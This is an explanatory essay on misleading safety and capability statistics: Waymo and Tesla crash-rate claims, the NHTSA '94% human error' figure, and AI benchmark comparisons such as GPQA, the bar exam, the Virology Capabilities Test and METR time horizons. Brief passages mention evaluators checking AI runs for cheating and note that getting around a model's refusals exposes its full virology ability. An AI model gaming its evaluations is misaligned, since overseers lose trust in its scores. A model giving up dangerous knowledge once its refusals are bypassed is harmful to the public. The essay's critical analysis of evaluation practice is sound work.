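In August 2026, a US car-safety campaign group claimed that Waymo is 5.5 times worse than a human driver and far more hazardous than comparable human-driven cars. The group's summary does not give the type of crash or the number of events. One of its links leads to an IIHS table of driver deaths by make and model, which suggests that the claim is about deaths.

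If the comparator is the average human driver, Waymo's own data are enough to test the claim:

| Outcome | Expected over 271 million miles if Waymo were 5.5 times worse | Reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Injury crashes | about 5,600 | about 183 |
| Serious-injury or fatal crashes | about 320 | about 3 |
| Fatal crashes | about 33 | at most about 3 |

The human rate in the last row comes from the IIHS study, which found about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but it includes them among the three serious crashes. The claim is wrong by a wide margin in every row, unless companies failed to report crashes on an enormous scale. They must report all crashes with injuries, and the regulator can take action if they don't.

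The claim could still be true of some unusually safe group of human-driven cars. Even if all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, that group would need a death rate about one-eleventh of the human average. A table of *driver* deaths may contain rates that low for some expensive new models, but it leaves out passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars who die in crashes involving those models. Waymo's count includes anyone who dies in a crash involving one of its cars, and its rate of driver deaths would be zero because its cars have no drivers. If the group making the claim compared the table's rates with Waymo's, it compared two different quantities.

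Simpler mistakes can also make Waymo look dangerous. The institute's sample contains 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, most of them trivial. Comparing all 372 with only the crashes that people report to the police makes Waymo look 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

Another mistake is to count crashes for humans but crashed vehicles for Waymo. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so counting crashes makes humans look only a little over half as dangerous as they are. An analyst who made both mistakes would find Waymo more than three times worse than people, even though the same records show it to be 68% better when compared correctly.

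### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths matter most, but their rarity makes them the hardest outcome to study. If the risk of a fatal event per mile is *r*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three, and it also gives the 3,000 faultless tests needed to support a claim of three nines.

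In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

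Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it needs to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower. At 4 million miles a week, this would take Waymo more than 50 years.

The IIHS study found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. That distance is too short to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, though many listeners would take the true statement "no deaths in 50 million miles" as proof that they are. Human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same rate would have none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 2.7 times the human one.

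By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles. At the institute's human rate, that distance would bring about 6 fatal crashes. Waymo had about 3 crashes that were serious or worse, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many of these were fatal. If none or one was, that would be fairly strong evidence that the cars are safer, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have so few fatal crashes less than 2% of the time. The chance is about 6% with two fatal crashes and 15% with three, and three would be weak evidence. This calculation is rough because the institute's human rate covers earlier years, wider areas and only four of the five places. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

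Waymo's 271 million miles are enough to learn a great deal about injuries but not much about deaths, which are rarer. The strength of the evidence depends on how many injuries or deaths would normally occur over those miles and how large the difference is. Some people object that Waymo's miles are too few compared with the trillions that Americans drive each year, but that imbalance is not a problem because almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

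### Tesla's miles between collisions

Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering made a bolder comparison at the same Senate hearing. In *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, Moravy (2026) said that Tesla cars using "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" travel an average of 5.1 million miles before a major collision, compared with a US average of 699,000, and called this a "seven-fold improvement". Despite its name, the system assists a driver, who must watch the road and be ready to take over.

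The division is correct, and it means 0.20 major collisions per million miles instead of 1.43, a reduction of 86%. But miles between crashes, like miles per gallon, are an awkward measure because equal increases don't produce equal reductions in the underlying rate. In an example that Waymo cites, going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash means 50% fewer crashes per mile, while going from 750,000 to 1 million means 25% fewer.

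The bigger problem with Tesla's comparison is that the driving it compares differs in much more than the software. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because they have no junctions or pedestrians. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on other roads, and drive a third of their miles on freeways. They average 3 crashes per million miles. Now suppose a driver-assistance system is exactly as safe as a human on each kind of road, but 90% of the miles people drive with it are on freeways. It will average 1.3 crashes per million miles. Its maker could announce 57% fewer crashes per mile, even though the system prevents none.

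In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023), the US transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published figures for Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. He accounted for the kinds of road where people used it and for the age of Tesla drivers, who include fewer of the young people who crash most. Most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. His result doesn't automatically apply to the newer software, which people also use in cities, but it shows that these two factors alone can account for a large difference. The comparison in Moravy's testimony adjusts for neither. The adjustment is needed even if the system drives in the "broadest range" of conditions, as Moravy stressed, because it could still do most of its miles on easy roads.

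Tesla's cars are also newer than the average US car, and their drivers choose when to switch the system on. Because a person is supervising, the 5.1-million-mile figure measures how well the person and the software do together. Moravy said that fully autonomous vehicles would "only further" these results, but the figure can't support that claim because it doesn't show how many crashes the supervisors prevented.

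Moravy cited as independent support the insurer Lemonade, which had cut its price per mile by about 50% for driving with the system on. Prices reflect marketing and competition as well as risk, but a 50% cut is still much weaker evidence of safety than "seven-fold" would suggest.

Tesla's cars have driven plenty of miles, so the company could fix most of these problems by publishing crashes and mileage for each type of road and comparing them with figures for similar drivers in cars of a similar age. It would need a separate count for its driverless taxis.

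### What Waymo can fairly claim

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the cities where they operate. Two teams found similar reductions using different methods, and the intervals are far from zero. Both teams counted actual crashes, so the result doesn't depend on any theory of why people crash, such as the popular claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. But the institute relied on Waymo for the mileage, and the exact size of the reduction depends on the choice of human comparator, especially in San Francisco. The evidence also suggests a reduction in serious injuries, but it rests on very few crashes. None of this evidence shows that other companies' cars are safer than people, or that Waymo's will be on freeways or in snow.

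An honest version of the February claim, with the newer data, could read:

> By the end of June 2026 our cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. They were in about 183 crashes that injured someone. We estimate that average human drivers would have been in about 1,020 on the same streets, so our cars had 82% fewer. About 3 of our crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. That is 95% fewer, but with so few crashes the true figure could be from 85% to 99%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Our cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they are involved in fewer deaths.

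Waymo could improve this by stating how many of the three crashes were fatal. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be "On city streets, Waymo's cars have had about a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver in the same areas." This uses the outcome with the most data, and the claimed safety advantage won't double after a few months with unusually few crashes.

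## From the causes of past crashes to the crashes a machine would prevent

Before driverless cars had covered enough miles for anyone to compare crash rates, their supporters mostly argued from human drivers' crashes. Their favourite claim was that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, which suggests that cars without human drivers would avoid nearly all of them. The 94% comes from a careful government survey, but the survey did not measure causes. Even a correct figure for causes wouldn't show how many crashes a machine would prevent.

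### What the survey recorded

From July 2005 to December 2007, investigators for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, went to crash scenes across the country while the police were still there. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had gone to the scene, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. The results are based on 5,471 crashes, which represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

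For each crash, the investigators normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. It was often the last failure in a chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) reports that they assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. In the other 2% it was unknown. The summary warns readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

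Investigators can choose different critical reasons for similar crashes. In one crash, a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres spun in heavy rain as its driver accelerated to pass a minivan. NHTSA used this crash to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the investigators gave the critical reason as the driver going too fast for the conditions. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, describes a Toyota with bald rear tyres that slid off a wet bend. The investigators gave the tyres as the critical reason for that crash and listed the driver's speed as an associated factor. The pickup therefore counts towards the 94% and the Toyota towards the 2%, although the investigators noted worn tyres, a wet road and too much speed in both cases.

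The 2% for vehicles may also be too low. The investigators mostly looked at vehicles from the outside, so they could spot a bald tyre much more easily than an internal fault.

### From "critical reason" to "root cause"

NHTSA soon dropped the caveats. In *Remarks* (2016), a speech to a conference on automated vehicles, the agency's head described 94% as the share of crashes that "can be tied back to a human choice or error". He said that if there were a way to account for all those choices, the country could potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes. He was using a statistic about the last failure before a crash to forecast how many crashes could be avoided or made less severe. Later that year, an opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-659* shortened the explanation to "simply put, driver error".

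The House of Representatives heard the claim in 2017, while considering laws on self-driving cars. In June, Bainwol (2017), speaking for carmakers, testified that 94% of crashes were "attributable to human behavior or error". In July, NHTSA's acting deputy head, Jack Danielson, spoke at the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing on road safety, *FAST Act Implementation* (2017). He said that 94% of serious crashes resulted from human choices, such as drinking, speeding and using a phone, and that automated driving systems "are capable of addressing critical cause" in over 90% of them. The phrase "critical cause" combines the survey's term with "cause", the word NHTSA had warned against.

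The word "choices" was also misleading. The largest group of driver errors in the survey, at 41%, were failures to recognise a hazard, for example because the driver was distracted or did not look properly. Another 33% were decision errors, such as driving too fast. Some distracted drivers had chosen to pick up a phone, but a driver who looks and fails to see a cyclist has not made a choice.

That September, federal guidance on automated vehicles, reproduced in Safe Home Alabama's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, described human error as the major factor in 94% of "all fatal crashes" and as their "root cause". The survey had not specifically sampled fatal crashes and had left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. A month later, the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017), a report for legislators, attributed 94% of crashes to human errors that autonomous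 vehicles could reduce.

By December 2018, NHTSA's web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* was using the claim that "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error" as the basis for automated vehicles' potential to save lives. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* found similar claims in material from the transport departments of Ohio, Utah and Iowa. The figure was also used in other arguments. In 2021 a Maine resident sent NHTSA's summary to state legislators to argue that vehicle safety inspections did nothing for safety, although the summary says that the survey included no detailed vehicle inspections.

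Most of these changes in wording were small enough to pass as paraphrase. A legislator who heard only the later versions could not have known that the survey report had rejected the interpretation.

### Homendy's objection and the later wording

In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy told the Associated Press that NHTSA should stop using the figure (*NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, Transport Topics). Homendy chaired the NTSB, which investigates crashes but does not regulate vehicles. Her main complaint was that blaming drivers "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the people who design roads and regulate vehicles. NHTSA promised to change the wording. According to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), it removed the figure from its materials within days, almost seven years after publishing the warning. Homendy also said in that interview that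 the automated vehicle industry had used NHTSA's web page to argue "Our car will just fix it".

Her own agency had made a similar claim at the July 2017 hearing, where the NTSB's witness said that more than 90% of crashes could be attributed to driver error.

Vice went too far in calling the statistic "made up", because it is a real finding about the last failure before a crash. Stanford CIS (2013), a research centre at Stanford's law school, also cites a 1979 study that identified human error as a definite or probable cause in 90% to 93% of the crashes it examined. That study covered only one small part of the country, but it suggests that the claim about human error isn't wildly wrong. The argument for automated vehicles fails mainly at the next step, the inference that they would prevent the crashes to which human error contributes.

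The industry's later statements often repeat that step without the number. In *Looking Under the Hood*, Farrah (2025), head of the US trade association for autonomous vehicles, told a House subcommittee that these vehicles improve safety by "removing human error from the equation", nearly the same phrase as on NHTSA's old web page. Farrah also cited a finding that over 55% of people injured or killed on the roads tested positive for alcohol or other drugs. A positive test does not show that a drug contributed to the crash. Danielson had told the House in 2017 that scientists had no accepted threshold for impairment by drugs.

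Fulton (2026), in *Written Testimony of Finch Fulton*, was more careful. Fulton, a former transport official who had worked on the 2017 guidance, told the same subcommittee in January 2026 that human error is the "final critical factor" in over 90% of crashes. The testimony added that this does not make it the only reason, and it did not turn the figure into a forecast of crashes prevented. It still referred to "roadway fatalities", which the survey did not sample separately. An accurate version would be:

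A US survey examined crashes from 2005 to 2007 that were serious enough to need an ambulance and a tow truck. In 94% of them, the last failure before the crash was a driver's. We cannot infer from this figure how many of those crashes an automated vehicle would have avoided.

### Why removing the driver may not remove the crash

If people do all the driving, the last failure before a crash will usually be a person's, however well they drive. Similarly, pharmacists set every dose in the invented hospital from the first section, so a pharmacist's mistake is probably the last failure before nearly every dosing injury. A software supplier could truthfully say that human error was behind almost all of those injuries, even though its software would injure ten times as many patients as the pharmacists do.

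A crash also usually has more than one cause, and removing any of them might prevent it. New tyres or a lower speed might have saved the driver of the pickup. If a tyre company and a software company each claimed credit for every crash its product might have prevented, their shares could add up to well over 100%.

A machine that replaces the driver has to do correctly whatever the driver did wrong. In the pickup, it would have had to recognise how slippery the road was, allow for the worn tyres and decide not to accelerate. Removing the driver does not ensure that the machine will do any of this.

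Machines also make errors. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software at first struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross the road and did not take the right evasive action, according to *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), a release from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. Stanford CIS observes that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer.

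A worked example shows how little the 94% settles. Suppose that human drivers have 1,000 crashes, 940 of which end in a driver's error, and that automated vehicles then do all the same driving:

| Driver-error crashes the machines avoid | New crashes they cause | Crashes left | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 940 | 0 | 60 | 94% fewer |
| 60% of them (564) | 100 | 536 | 46% fewer |
| 20% of them (188) | 250 | 1,062 | 6% more |

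The share of crashes due to human error is 94% in every row. A machine could prevent a larger share than that, because it might also avoid some of the other 60 crashes, for instance by detecting ice that no driver could see.

### A third of crashes, or 72%?

*What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) used the same survey to try to estimate the benefit. The three insurance institute researchers sorted the driver-related factors in each crash into five types: perceiving hazards, predicting what others will do, planning and deciding, controlling the vehicle, and incapacitation, which covers drunkenness, illness and sleep.

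They then imagined that every vehicle on the road was automated, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but otherwise made the same mistakes as people. Such vehicles would avoid the 23% of crashes that involved only perception errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation, or 33% in total. The remaining 67% could still happen. Errors in planning and deciding played a part in 41% of all crashes, errors in vehicle control in 23% and errors in prediction in 17%. These figures add up to more than 67% because some crashes involved more than one type of error.

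PAVE (2020), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, objected the same day, arguing that designers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. The study had found speeding in 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%. PAVE added these figures to the 34% that news reports gave as the study's main result, and concluded that automated vehicles would prevent 72% of crashes. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, PAVE compared the institute's assumption to saying that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round.

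PAVE was right that 33% is a poor forecast for cars whose designers put safety first. The institute largely agreed, since it said in its release that avoiding the other two-thirds of crashes would require programming cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. It was warning companies not to give in to passengers who want to arrive sooner.

But the 72% is probably too high, even on PAVE's assumptions. Adding 23% and 15% counts a crash twice if it involved both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre. The sum is also right only if obeying the law would have prevented all these crashes, and some may also have involved a misjudgement or a clumsy swerve. This is the same mistake as in the 94% argument, on a smaller scale. And a car can obey the speed limit and still go too fast for the weather, as the Toyota did on the wet bend.

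Both figures are shares of crashes, not deaths, although PAVE's statement described the study as being about "current road deaths". The carmakers' association made a similar substitution when it replied that even cutting traffic fatalities by a third would be something to be proud of, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). Incapacitation of every kind accounted for 10% of crashes in the study, whereas drunk driving alone accounts for 30% of deaths, according to Fulton's testimony. Automated vehicles cannot drive drunk, so they might prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

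### The benefit may still be real

A benefit can be real even if an argument for it is bad. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues warn against deploying autonomous vehicles without adequately assessing their safety. But they think widespread use would probably eliminate the many crashes that impaired, distracted or reckless drivers cause. They are unsure about crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

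Rejecting the 94% argument therefore removes one reason to expect automated vehicles to be safer, but it is not evidence that they are dangerous. The institute's 33% figure also does not cap what a cautious system could achieve, because it applies to cars that make decisions as badly as people do. Legislators who hear either figure should ask for measured crash rates, such as those now available for Waymo, which reflect both the crashes that the machines avoid and the ones they cause.

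## Expressing a test score as a level of human ability

A robotaxi company can compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets. The maker of a general AI model seldom has such records, so it tests the model and compares the score with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. It then calls the model "PhD-level" or "better than 94% of experts". These descriptions can be true of the test and still lead people to expect too much or too little of the model.

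### How a score became a doctorate

The term "PhD-level" comes largely from GPQA, a 2023 test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. In September 2024 OpenAI tested people with doctorates and its new model, o1, on a selected subset of the questions. The people scored about 70% and o1 scored about 78%. OpenAI added that this didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the model to a PhD-level expert in anything.

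Calling a model "PhD-level" because of its test score is fair only if the test samples the work that earns a PhD. Universities award doctorates for original research that takes years, and GPQA's multiple-choice questions cover only part of what researchers know. "PhD-level" also suggests that the model could plan an experiment and notice when it has gone wrong, which the questions did not test. It would be accurate to say that the model "answers hard science questions as well as specialists do."

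A fair comparison needs people with suitable expertise who try to do well, because unmotivated participants make a model look better. *GPQA* also tested experts from other fields, who scored 34% despite having the internet and spending over half an hour on a typical question. The same model could therefore be far better than one group of highly educated people and level with another. Companies don't always say which group they mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard that covers human baselines, notes that some reports claim scores "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of superhuman performance.

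The model and the people it is compared with also have to be tested under the same conditions. OpenAI once replaced the multiple-choice questions in a test of laboratory protocols with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. Anyone who compared the model's score on the new version with people's scores on the old one would be comparing results from two different tests.

Finally, the score has to predict how well the model performs in real use, where problems don't come as clear questions with known answers. The only sure way to check this is to measure the model's performance in real use.

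### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates must pass to practise, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400, above the pass mark in every state that used that exam.

Eric Martínez examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The 90th percentile roughly matched figures for people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are repeating the exam because they failed it in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez kept GPT-4's score the same and changed the comparison group:

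| Compared with | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---:|---:|
| February candidates | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The right row depends on the question. A law school comparing GPT-4 with its graduates would need the row for first-time candidates. A client considering GPT-4 instead of a lawyer would need the last row, because people who fail the exam can't practise. Even that row overstates the model's ability as a lawyer, because the exam doesn't test whether someone can interview a nervous client or find the facts of a case.

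Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the exam but found problems with how the essays had been marked, so the total of 298 is uncertain. The reanalysis did not overturn the pass, but it changed the comparison from "better than nine in ten" to "about average among people who qualify". A reader could not have discovered this difference by checking the score.

The case is dated and doesn't show what current models can do in law or any other field. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that GPT-4 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person five minutes. It estimates that the best public models of November 2026 can complete about half of harder tasks that take 27 hours, roughly 300 times as long.

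### The Virology Capabilities Test

"Better than 94% of experts" comes from *Virology Capabilities Test*, a 2025 paper by Götting and colleagues. The test has 322 questions about how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments with viruses. Dozens of virologists contributed to it, and it concentrates on practical knowledge that people tend to learn in the lab. Each question offers several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies all the true statements and no false ones.

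Thirty-six virologists answered questions from their own specialities and averaged 22.1%. They could use the internet, but not AI models or colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the full test and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions.

The comparison of o3 with virologists has a better human baseline than most, because the experts were specialists and each answered questions in their own field. But there were only 36 of them, so outscoring 94% means outscoring 34 people. If the 36 were a random sample of virologists, the 95% uncertainty interval for the share that o3 would beat would run from about 81% to 99%, and volunteers for a long, difficult test are probably not a random sample. A listener might also mistake 94% for the chance that o3's advice is right, when o3 got more than half of the questions wrong under the strict marking. The comparison also leaves out help from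 colleagues, whom a virologist would normally ask about a failed experiment.

The more serious mistake is to treat the percentile as a measure of laboratory risk. The risk that someone will misuse a model to make a virus can't be calculated from the 94% figure, because that risk depends on how many people would try, what stops them now and how much good advice would help.

A randomised trial came closer to measuring the effect of the advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks resembling the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five without it (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and because so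 few people completed the core series, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

The two results don't conflict, because good answers to written questions may not help a beginner much if the beginner lacks manual skill or doesn't know what to ask. A trained biologist might gain more than these novices did, and so might anyone using a newer model. The test is good evidence that o3 could give specialist advice that few people could otherwise get, which is a sound reason for safeguards, but it would be false to say that o3 beats 94% of virologists at making viruses.

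### How METR turns ability into hours

METR expresses AI ability as a length of time instead of a job title. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed (for two people who need one hour and four hours, this is two hours). The model then attempts each task six times. A program marks most of the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as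 the human time rises:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* increases, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The recent doubling time is about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase every year.

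METR needed new tasks because the best models could already complete nearly all the old ones. It regarded any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on the old set, where only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times and the rest had estimates (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates the resulting uncertainty with one model, whose horizon was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times in the new set are also mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

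The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by the usual difference between one person and another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A true horizon of 10 hours could appear as 4 or 23.

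A model with a 27-hour time horizon is also not 27 times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

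### Why 27 hours is not a long unsupervised shift

The hours in "a 27-hour time horizon" describe how long a person would need for a task. The phrase sounds as if someone could leave the machine alone for 27 hours, a reading METR itself rejects. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a successful run might take an afternoon.

The threshold is also only 50%. A manager who wants a contractor to succeed 19 times out of 20 needs a much shorter task. Suppose that a model's chance of success is 50% on 27-hour tasks and 80% on tasks a fifth as long. METR's curve then gives:

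| Chance of success wanted | Longest task, in human time |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last rows are rough illustrations, not measurements. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the same model could have a horizon of 27 hours or 8 minutes, depending on how often the user can tolerate failure.

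Trying again may not help as much as a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task helps only if it is one of those with mixed results. But a model that fails half the time can still be very useful if someone can easily check its work and discard the failures.

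The person in the comparison is also new to the project. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code would be faster. When METR tried a handful of real problems from its own code in 2025, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio held for the longest tasks, work that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours, though a handful of problems is weak evidence for such a large adjustment.

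Most jobs also involve other people, unclear aims and results that no program can grade. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The November update included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

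Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. A model that stops halfway gets the same score as one that deletes the customer database, though only the second needed supervision.

### What OpenAI found in its own offices

OpenAI has measured how its models do on work that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code OpenAI uses to run its finished models.

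If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the 50% point for this work is around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about current ability.

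That goes too far, because the extrapolated horizons are not METR's own measurements, and finishing without any help is a stricter standard for a vague request than for a precise one. Nobody has published how often human researchers complete the same assignments unaided. Some of the assignments may be impossible, and people often have to ask what their colleague meant. Without a human baseline, OpenAI's figures measure usefulness at OpenAI and don't give a level of human ability. They do show that a horizon measured on tidy tasks shouldn't be applied unchanged to office work.

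In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also used a job title, announcing that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is useful because few people would guess it from the title. Most interns can't do several days of a skilled researcher's work, so the title understates what the system can do. But an employer also expects an intern to manage most simpler jobs, and "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the system succeeds.

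### Scores that make AI look weaker than it is

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, for example by giving it tools, clear instructions and time to reason. A tester who skips this may report that AI can't do something when the test showed only that the model failed with that set-up.

Academic papers often have this fault. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in *Frontier Lag*, comparing the models on an index of overall ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The typical paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 8 points. Yet about half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning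 models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

One paper describes a hypothetical study that gives a cheap model a bare question, with no tools or web search, and is reported under the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". An accurate headline would name the model and the settings. The paper's estimate of the gap is less certain than the number of papers reviewed suggests, because most of them don't give the date of testing. Among the 746 that gave a date and tested models with a score on the index, the typical gap was only 3.5 points. The paper also doesn't repeat any of the studies, so it can't show how many conclusions would change.

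Even a careful study can go out of date while people are still quoting it. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. By February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was describing a material speed-up from newer models. It said the true benefit was probably larger than measured, because some programmers had refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. The 19% figure therefore describes the tools of early 2025 rather than AI in general. A time horizon that grows tenfold a year goes out of date just as fast.

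The human baseline can also understate AI's ability. METR's human times come only from people who finished the task, so the model is compared with a person who never fails. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

In safety testing, a score that understates a model's ability may be more dangerous than one that overstates it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some companies have reported results only for models with their safeguards switched on. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test, but someone who gets around the refusals will have access to its full ability.

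### What lay readers make of a score

No experiment seems to have tested directly what people conclude from "PhD-level" or from a percentile, but there is some anecdotal evidence. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes chief executives who changed their companies' strategy because they took METR's chart to mean that AI might replace whole departments, which METR doesn't measure. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. Court and colleagues list faith in numerical scores among the misconceptions they often meet, though they didn't survey anyone. The staff who introduced the translation software at the Ohio emergency call centre couldn't have misread its scores, because their supplier had given them no test results.

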